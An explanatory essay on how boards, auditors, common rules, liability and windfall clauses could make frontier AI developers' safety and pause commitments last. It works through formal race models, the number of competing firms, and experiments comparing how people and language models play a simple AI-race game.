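# Institutions that could make AI developers' safety commitments last and keep competition among developers stable

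## What would it take for a safety commitment to last?

A safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to do or avoid something in order to reduce the risk from its AI systems. A company might promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, to guard it against theft, or to hold it back until safeguards work. Developers made most of these promises voluntarily. Keeping them takes time and money, so each company has reasons to weaken a promise once it starts to limit what the company can do against its rivals. Company boards, outside auditors, industry bodies, legislatures and international agreements could help hold developers to their promises. How much they can do depends on what the developers have promised and on what makes a promise worth keeping.

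### What developers promise

The commitments with the most at stake come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models or ones close to them. The Brookings Institution's *With AI we need both competition and safety* notes that there are only a handful of these companies. Many of their leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026: the heads of Anthropic, Google and Meta, OpenAI's president, and xAI founder Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to run internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and set up board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Breaking it carries no legal penalty, though the signatories left open the possibility of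 turning its steps into law.

Developers set out most of the detail of their safety commitments in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025.

| Subject of the promise | Frameworks that cover it, of twelve |
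|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Security for model weights (the parameters a thief would need to run the model) | 11 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

Promises to stop, which could hurt a developer the most, are less common than promises of security measures. The last two rows slightly overstate the industry's commitments, because both include Anthropic, which withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026, and because METR counted frameworks that covered a subject even if they made no firm promise. California law now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each developer still sets its own thresholds.

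Some promises are about disclosure. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, the company publishes Risk Reports that explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it thinks the benefits are worth the risk.

Pause commitments, promises to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are not ready, usually take an if-then form. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

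His worked example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon as an expert adviser would. The developer names that ability in advance as a tripwire, then tests its models for it. The ideal test would check whether novices given a laboratory and the model could build and release a weapon. Since nobody can run that test, testers use easier ones, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire. If a model does well, a cautious developer acts before anyone has shown that it has the full ability, which leaves a margin for error. The developer must by then be able to ensure that determined users reliably fail to get the advice out of the model and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even store such a model, which probably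 means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

Part of the promise's appeal is political, because people who disagree about when such a model will arrive can both support it. Those who think the model is imminent expect real safeguards soon, and those who think it will never arrive expect the promise to require little beyond some tests. But a developer can also sign while the promise requires almost nothing, and nobody learns whether the developer will keep it until the tripwire is close and the safeguards are due.

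Loose wording makes even that moment hard to judge. Karnofsky quotes Google DeepMind's framework of the time, which let the company either pause work or bring in "additional protocols". An outsider could hardly call either a breach.

### Conditions and revisions

A developer's safety commitment can be unconditional, or conditional on its rivals accepting the same limit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered both kinds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access whether or not anyone else did. But limits on the rate of progress would need agreement among companies in democratic countries and, ideally, some agreement with authoritarian governments. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on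 one condition* that in December Amodei backed a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

The argument for making commitments conditional is that a developer that stops alone may improve safety very little. Anthropic reasons that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together.

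The difficulty is that somebody has to establish whether the condition holds. Anthropic has made two promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or sharply accelerate AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their level of protection. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Where the evidence is missing, neither promise requires a delay, so in a secretive industry both may rarely come into force. (The company adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.)

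Developers change their promises, and sometimes they should, because tests go out of date and a safeguard can turn out to address the wrong threat. A durable, or "sticky", commitment is one that a developer keeps even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and changes only through a known procedure and for stated reasons. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance. The company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect and records the differences. Its change log lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and the older texts remain online.

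A procedure for revising commitments doesn't settle whether a revision was fair. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Karnofsky pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It may still have broken promises on which people had based important decisions, as Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

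It seems more useful to ask why the developer changed its commitment. New evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary is a good reason to drop it. Finding that the safeguard is expensive is a poor reason, because the developer made the promise to keep the safeguard in place even if it proved expensive. Rivals' conduct falls somewhere between the two, and a developer that intends to rely on it should say so prominently in the original promise.

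### When a costly promise is worth keeping

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Carried over to a developer with a costly promise, the idea gives a simple condition for keeping it:

G < p × L

Here G is the developer's gain from breaking the promise, p is the chance that the breach becomes known, and L is the loss that follows if it does.

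Suppose honouring a pause would cost a developer 2 billion dollars, and outsiders have a 20 percent chance of finding out if it secretly carries on. The loss from exposure must then exceed 2 / 0.2 = 10 billion dollars for breaking the promise to cost more, on average, than keeping it. That threshold falls to 4 billion if the chance of exposure is 50 percent, and rises to 40 billion if it is 5 percent.

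The 20 percent chance of exposure might be the product of a 50 percent chance that somebody notices what the developer did and a 40 percent chance that the wording is clear enough for others to agree that it was a breach. Vague wording therefore weakens a promise in the same way as poor inspection. Exposure also depends on whether people pay attention. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post about the promises that sixteen companies made in May 2024, complained that people paid almost no attention to what such policies contained or whether companies followed them.

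In theory, a heavier penalty can make up for rare detection, and it is often cheaper than hiring inspectors. This probably works less well for AI developers, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth and a penalty may come after the harm. Becker also recorded a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction deters more than the size of the punishment, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained it. Making detection more likely therefore looks safer than relying on heavier penalties.

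The gain from breaking a commitment also changes over time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards potentially record-breaking share offerings, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), although OpenAI said it would not go public that year. A delay just before such an offering could cost far more than the same delay a year earlier. A promise that passed Becker's test when it was signed can therefore fail it later, so a durable commitment has to pass even when delay is most expensive.

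The formula also leaves out much about motives. Employees may resign over a broken promise, which adds to L, and some leaders will keep their word even at a loss. Others may sincerely believe that keeping it would do harm. A developer that expects a pause to give a more reckless rival the lead will count avoiding that as part of G, and an assurance about the rival might change its mind when a fine of any plausible size might not.

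### Stable and unstable competition

Plural competition is a market in which several independent frontier developers compete and none dominates. It is stable if the rivalry continues without stripping away safety work or giving one developer lasting control. Brookings holds that competition and safety can coexist, and events in September 2026 gave this slight support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development. But endorsements are easy to make, and Huamani and Chan point out that although the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, the labs' proposals depend instead on mutual action and some government regulation.

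Competition among several developers can break down if they race by cutting safety work. Suppose five developers each skip a two-month test because they expect the others to skip it. All five release two months sooner, their ranking stays the same, and every model is less safe. Researchers use formal models of such races to work out when developers would do this.

Another danger is that one developer pulls decisively ahead. Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration in AI research includes a doubling of the rate of progress. If only one developer reached that doubled rate, its lead would grow every year by a year's worth of progress at the old rate. It could give up some of that lead to be more cautious, as Anthropic has promised to do for as long as it believes its lead is significant. But its rivals could no longer discipline it, and a government that had come to depend on its models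 might hesitate to punish it.

Pacts among rivals can also unravel after a single defection. Suppose five developers each agree to delay only if the other four do. If one defects, the other four are no longer committed, even if they were all content with the arrangement. Conditional commitments make a pact easier to start, because nobody has to go first, but also more fragile. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every frontier developer, can survive a defection if an outside authority punishes the defector and holds the others to the rule.

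### The jobs an institution can do

An institution can make commitments more durable, or competition more stable, by doing one or more of these jobs:

1. Detect breaches, which raises p. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would do this, and he compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The work depends on verification, which means checking that a party keeps its promise without relying on its word. Between countries that may require new technology, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a list from August 2026, includes faster development of tools that would let mutually distrustful parties make agreements.
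2. Make breaches costly, which raises L. Fines, lost contracts and legal liability all count, and so does embarrassment, which is most of what the White House accord has to offer.
3. Bind rivals together, which lowers G, because a developer that delays no longer loses ground to one that carries on. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes that the industry write binding safety rules under government oversight, as parts of the financial industry do.
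4. Govern revisions, by deciding who may change a promise, on what grounds and with how much notice. Anthropic's board has the final say over changes to Anthropic's own policy, so the body that approves an amendment belongs to the company that benefits from it.
5. Supply expertise. Inspectors, regulators and boards all need people who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one and who have no stake in the answer. Anthropic looks for reviewers with experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in the company and no dependence on its business. Such reviewers are scarce. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), report the company's view that no well-established organisations yet exist for broad outside review, and reply that a commitment from Anthropic to work with such bodies would help to create them.

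## Why does competition wear commitments down?

A developer's gain from breaking a promise, the G in the condition G < p × L, depends heavily on what its rivals do. Researchers have built formal models of AI races to work out how large that gain is and when companies that care only about profit would slow down anyway. Nobody has measured the dangers and payoffs these models use, so the numbers below are illustrative. The models are more useful for showing the conditions under which a promise to slow down can survive.

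### An early model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known early model of an AI race in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent and money, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

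Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the second team could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.9. The leader therefore has to cut its safety until the second team no longer gains by undercutting it, which happens at 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The second team could then win only by dropping to 0.1, which would be worth 0.1 to it, the same as losing (0.5 × 0.2). The leader wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster. Both teams would have been better off keeping to full safety.

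In this model, a bigger lead or less enmity makes the winner safer. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that telling teams more about their positions in the race can raise the risk of disaster. This seems to weaken the case for more openness among developers, but the result probably depends heavily on the assumption that each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can watch a rival and respond.

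### Two developers that can watch each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A developer's capability A is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold, which reflects alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. Once that developer is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both developers' profits. The hazard is the chance of a disaster per unit of time.

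Until then, developer i earns a profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_j is its rival's capability and α is larger than β. Take α = 0.06 and β = 0.02, and read them as monthly rates. A month of racing raises a developer's own profit by about 6 percent and lowers its rival's by about 2 percent. If both race, both profits grow by α − β = 0.04, or about 4 percent a month.

Suppose g is 0.5, so that developers who pace together move along the safety threshold at half speed. Their profits grow by 2 percent a month, without risk. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 to monthly growth, but exposes both developers to the hazard. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, joint pacing beats joint racing whenever the hazard exceeds 2 percent a month.

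The table shows the value of pacing and racing in multiples of a developer's starting monthly profit, with a discount rate of 5 percent a month. Pacing is worth 1 / (0.05 − 0.02), and racing is worth 1 / (0.05 − 0.04 + hazard). An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither developer gains by changing course alone.

| Monthly hazard | Both pace | Both race | What can be an equilibrium |
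|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.3 | 50.0 | Only racing |
| 2.5% | 33.3 | 28.6 | Racing or pacing |
| 4% | 33.3 | 20.0 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 2.5 percent, two developers can remain stuck in a race even though both would be better off pacing, because slowing down alone helps so little. The hazard depends on the more capable developer, so if two equally capable developers are racing and one slows, the other keeps the hazard going and takes the lead. A developer that is already ahead can do slightly better by holding at the threshold, which avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. But it loses α for every unit of capability it gives up, and because its rival is still racing, it doesn't gain β from matching restraint. Holding back alone is therefore worthwhile only when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.03 here.

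Between 2 and 3 percent, then, the joint gain makes pacing possible, but the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other. Pacing holds because each developer expects that if it broke away, its rival would notice and start racing too, leaving the one that broke away with 28.6 instead of 33.3.

A pact that would have held early on may fail if developers sign it late. If capabilities are already well above the safety threshold, developers have to pause while safety catches up, with no growth in the meantime and continued risk from the models they have already built. With the numbers above and a hazard of 2.5 percent, two evenly matched developers would rather race than wait more than about 3.6 months.

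### Hidden progress

Frontier developers use models internally before releasing them, so a rival's latest progress may be invisible for months. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a capability and revealing it. A developer that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before anyone can respond, where g is the pacing speed as a fraction of the racing speed. With a six-month lag and g = 0.5, that lead equals three months of racing. The lead lasts because both developers race at the same speed once the rival finds out.

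Pacing can last only if the lag is below a maximum, L*. With the same illustrative numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives an L* of about 22 months at a hazard of 2.5 percent, but only about 3.5 months at 2.1 percent. Below 2 percent no lag is short enough, and at 3 percent or more pacing can hold at any lag. Hidden progress is therefore most damaging where the danger is barely high enough to justify slowing down. Racing is possible at every lag, so even immediate disclosure would not guarantee restraint. To shorten the lag, Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators who track a developer's internal research.

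The model assumes that everyone knows exactly where the safety threshold lies, which makes cooperation easier than it would be among real developers, who disagree about this. But it also assumes that developers count a disaster only as lost profit. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

Slow detection does even more damage when stopping is irreversible, as it is in an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (July 2026). *Racing to Ruin* starts from an exchange in Davos that January, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In the model, a developer that stops has to wait for its rival to notice. During that time its own technology stands still, its rival's improves, and the danger keeps growing.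 If noticing takes long enough, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

Trust matters as well as speed of detection. When each developer thinks its rival is probably the kind that would never stop, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium. When trust is moderate, the developers may either stop immediately or never stop. At that level of trust, somewhat faster detection can make stopping immediately unstable, because a developer that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

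### When a larger disaster does not deter

In Fudenberg and Koh's models more danger favours restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no such effect. Tan considers two players, each ready to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI able to do all human cognitive work). Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first player to deploy takes a prize V and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both lose D. The expected payoffs are

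First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: −(1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. If π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100, going first beats going second once the prize exceeds 10 / 0.5 = 20, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds (10 + 50) / 0.5 = 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". With a prize of 50, a player deploys first despite expecting to lose 35, because it would expect to lose 50 by going second. Doubling D to 200 leaves the lower limit at 20 and raises the upper one to 220, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

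Good intentions can make matters worse when each player trusts its own system more than its rival's, because a player then deploys sooner the more it fears catastrophe. Suppose each player thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, deploying first seems to reduce expected losses by 100 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 10, which is enough to lower the smallest prize for which a player will deploy from 20 to zero.

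The argument relies on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys straight away. If holding back made it more likely that neither deployed, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins, allows stable cooperation when the danger is large enough. So the disagreement is largely about whether a rival would respond to restraint. Tan's result seems most relevant to the last weeks before a deployment, and much less relevant to years of development, when developers have many chances to see what the others are doing.

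### Three developers and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of an industry with three developers to estimate how much time and safety are at stake. The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research, and the rest to serve customers.

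When the three developers race, each puts half of its computing power into capability research. The stretch takes 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule instead sets the same research share for all three, at the level that maximises their joint payoff, the stretch takes 69 months and the probability falls to about 6 percent.

Gan's inputs are scenarios rather than estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model adds the comparison with the common rule and an account of how strong the competitive pressure must be to produce a race that fast.

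#### How much a lower research share delays arrival

The arrival time T depends on the research share x through the formula

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here x₀ and T₀ are the racing values, 50 percent and 18 months. Gan assumes that research capacity doubles every year, so e^(γT) equals 2^(T/12). The exponent ε is one half, so quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research.

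Suppose every developer halves its share from 50 to 25 percent. The racing path gives 2^(18/12) = 2.83, and subtracting 1 leaves 1.83. Halving the share multiplies this by the square root of 2, giving 2.59, and adding 1 makes 3.59. The new arrival time is 12 × log₂(3.59) = 22.1 months.

Halving the research effort thus adds only about four months, because computing power keeps growing and a slower developer has more of it by the time it reaches each later stage. The common rule can stretch the period to 69 months only by cutting capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power, which is close to a complete halt. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best share for capability research would be 7.7 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

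#### Why the developers race

Delay helps in Gan's model because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. A developer will wait another month if doing so sufficiently lowers cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. Under the common rule, the industry waits if the reduction is at least 0.0025, which matches the monthly discount rate. A racing developer requires a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much.

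Part of the difference arises because each developer bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which triples the requirement to 0.0075. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for commercial leadership. A developer that arrives a year before two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together. Nobody has observed this advantage in the market. Gan chose its value so that racing developers would devote half their computing power to research, as the scenario assumes.

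Gan finds that catastrophe is more probable when developers race than under the common rule, both because they are in a contest and because they don't count all the hazard they create. The contest's share of this gap depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, but removing it after developers have to count all the hazard closes only 39 percent. The two causes multiply each other, so it would be a mistake to attribute nearly all of the extra danger to commercial rivalry.

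#### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan also works out what happens when one developer holds back and the other two respond as best they can.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one restrained | Catastrophe probability, all restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

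Even a developer that almost stops its capability research achieves only 27 percent of what the common rule would. The probability falls from 75 to 57 percent, mostly because the developer cuts its own hazard, which is a third of the industry's total in the model. The probability would have fallen to about 61 percent even if rivals had not slowed at all, so their response to its example accounts for only about 4 points of the drop. With a smaller prize, rivals could even speed up in response to modest restraint.

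This supports the usual case for conditional commitments, although it doesn't show that acting alone is pointless. A fall of 18 points would be very large if the scenario were right. But the restrained developer lowers its own chance of winning the prize, and would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, a voluntary promise to keep to the coordinated share would not hold.

#### Why auditing safety does not slow the race

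The White House accord provides for safety audits but does not limit how fast developers move. In Gan's model, the accord therefore does not slow the race, because each developer still gains just as much from arriving early.

Audits could still reduce the danger by getting developers to do more safety work. If every developer raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. But more safety work makes speed less dangerous, so developers would respond by raising their capability share from 50 percent to the maximum of 75. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the probability would fall to 4.1 percent. If audits made safety research more productive instead, faster racing would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit.

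Gan doesn't model how well the audits work, and the result applies only to safety audits. Reporting how far a developer's internal models have advanced is a different task, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model it helps pacing directly.

Immediate publication of all capability findings would go further still. In Gan's model, it slows developers to the coordinated pace without a rule, because nobody can get ahead and everyone bears the full hazard of their own research. But this requires every developer to publish everything immediately, and in practice developers publish late and leave things out. The model also doesn't account for foreign rivals, who can read the releases too.

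#### Where the calibration fails

If the full-speed stretch is shorter than about 13 months, the assumed 50 percent research share is not an equilibrium for any size of advantage from arriving early. The same total danger is then packed into fewer months, so hurrying through the dangerous stages reduces exposure more. With a nine-month stretch, a developer whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could. A stretch that short is plausible, since the median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model run from 9 to 18 months. If Gan instead keeps the incentive from the prize at its original strength, the shorter stretches produce an even faster race.

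The calibration also fails when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because developers would then race past the 50 percent share even with no prize for arriving early. Between these extremes the model works, but the gap between racing and coordination varies. If the full-speed probability is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8 percent, and the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

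Two simplifying assumptions matter throughout. The first is that each developer picks one research share and keeps it, so developers cannot punish a rival that speeds up or reward one that slows down. The second, which is optimistic, is that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists everywhere.

### How people and language models play the race

The models assume that developers act on calculation. Two studies from 2026 tested how people and language models actually behave in a simple race.

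In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more immediately. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 units and safe development earned 1. Against an unsafe rival, it earned 2 and safe development earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

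Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds that player had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In a nine-round race with the 90 percent maximum, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 units each. A player who always chose unsafe against a safe rival would win 121.6 units but have only a 10 percent chance of keeping them. This created a temptation to choose unsafe just once, which would be enough to beat a rival who always chose safe and would earn about 99 units on average.

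Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. Participants played no more safely under the 90 percent maximum than under the 60 percent one, and their appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. In later exploratory analyses of 338 participants, the rival's last move did predict their choices. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would play unsafe next by about 1.8.

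The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, players tended to choose unsafe play less often the further ahead they were, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The experiment didn't randomly assign the rival's moves or the players' positions, so both patterns are only associations. Unsafe play also endangered only the player who chose it, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one company's failure would ruin everyone.

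The second study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), had seven language models play the same two-player game. It compared 420 sequences of play by the models, 60 from each, with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The figure was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5, 54 for GPT-5.4-nano, 73 for Gemini-3-Flash and 83 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the highest of the seven.

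Players with similar averages can behave differently. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns, people's play fell into all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three mostly safe ones. In the models the researchers tested for this, changing the persona assigned in the instructions from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

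The language models may not have followed the game well. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered questions about the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but was right only 22 percent of the time about how a move changed the state of the race and 17 percent of the time about expected payoffs. That model was not one of the seven, so the check is only a reason for caution about the method. Still, language models seem to be poor stand-ins for rival developers. The human result is more useful here because it suggests that one visible breach could lead others to break their promises even if the underlying danger had not changed.

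### What an institution would have to change

How hard an institution's job is depends on how dangerous developers believe the race is. If they think the hazard is high enough for joint pacing to be worthwhile, the institution mainly has to convince each developer that the others will slow down, and let it see quickly whether they have. To do this, the institution needs a common starting date and inspectors with access to internal research. In the example with a 2.1 percent hazard, inspections every six months would be too infrequent, because joint pacing fails if it takes more than 3.5 months to detect that a developer hasn't slowed down.

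If developers think the hazard is lower than that, being able to observe each other won't be enough, and somebody has to change the payoffs. At a hazard of 1 percent in the same example, breaking away from joint pacing raises a developer's value from 33.3 to 50 months of starting profit if its rival responds by racing, so the expected penalty, p × L, must exceed about 17 months of profit. If the rival keeps obeying the rule, the gain is about 67 months, so a common rule needs enforcement even when most developers comply. Gan notes that a secret advance would still improve a developer's odds under a rule that everyone else obeyed. The rule also has to cover speed, since a developer can meet every safety requirement and still race.

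Another approach is to make winning matter less. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. In the two-team example above, suppose the winner must give half of its prize to causes that both teams value 80 percent as much as keeping the money. The leader can then raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.36, which lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 64 percent. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no developer risks being bound alone. The weakness is that the winner might be powerful enough to refuse to pay.

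Liability makes the first developer to deploy pay for a failure. In Tan's model, the suicide region disappears when that private liability reaches twice the cost D that each player would bear. Tan concedes that no court could collect after an existential disaster, but argues that a developer cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be existential or merely ruinous, so the prospect of paying for the lesser disaster should deter it from risking either. This seems right, but it works only if the developer expects to have the money to pay and expects a government to make it pay.

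## Is it safer to have many developers or few?

The race models mostly take the number of developers as given, but governments can change it. They can allow or block mergers, fund a new developer, or restrict the chips that every developer needs. Having more developers probably increases the pressure to hurry, but it also makes it harder for one company to control the technology.

### Why more firms can mean less safety

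*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

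There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms race anyway. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) described a milder outcome, in which companies cut their safety work only until winning was barely worthwhile. A company would have reason to stop there if dropping out protected it from the danger. But as Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a catastrophe caused by another firm would hit it too, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

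A much cruder model than the published one shows how this can happen. Suppose N identical firms race to build AGI, and each puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to its speed, and the winner causes a disaster with probability x. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others. Every firm loses 100 in a disaster.

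A little more speed raises a firm's chance of winning. Winning is worth 100 × (1 − x) more than losing, because the risk of disaster is the same either way. But if the firm does win, its extra speed makes a disaster more likely, which turns a gain of 100 into a loss of 100. When the wait for AGI is too short to matter, these effects balance at

x = (N − 1) / (3N − 1)

When two firms compete, each puts 20 percent of its resources into speed. When five compete, each puts in 28.6 percent. With two firms, each expects to gain 0.8 × 100 / 2 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 from the arrival of AGI. With five, each expects to lose about 14. Each keeps racing because a firm that dropped out would expect to lose about 29 when one of the other four succeeded.

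### Why extra resources can help or hurt

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes doom less likely when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more likely when there are more.

The simplified race shows the same pattern. In the table, "scarce" means a firm putting everything into speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI, with future payoffs discounted at 10 percent a year. "Plentiful" means the wait is too short to matter.

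| Firms | Chance of disaster, scarce resources | Chance of disaster, plentiful resources | Value of AGI to each firm, plentiful resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 20.0% | +20 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.6% | −14 |

When two firms compete, each expects to gain from AGI, so they hurry to avoid a long wait. Extra resources shorten the wait, which lets the firms devote a larger share of their resources to safety. When five firms compete, each expects to lose from AGI and has a reason to hold back because it benefits from delay, but extra resources remove that reason.

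The critical number here is three only because of the payoffs chosen. Nobody knows what it is for real developers, so a government can't use this result to judge whether giving today's companies more chips would make them safer. The effect of adding firms seems less sensitive to the details. In Gan's model, where each new developer has its own computing power, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five.

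### Mergers and commitments

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. In the table, going from five firms to two when resources are scarce lowers the chance of disaster from 26.7 to 23.9 percent, and generous support for the two lowers it further to 20 percent. Giving the same support to all five would raise the chance from 26.7 to 28.6 percent.

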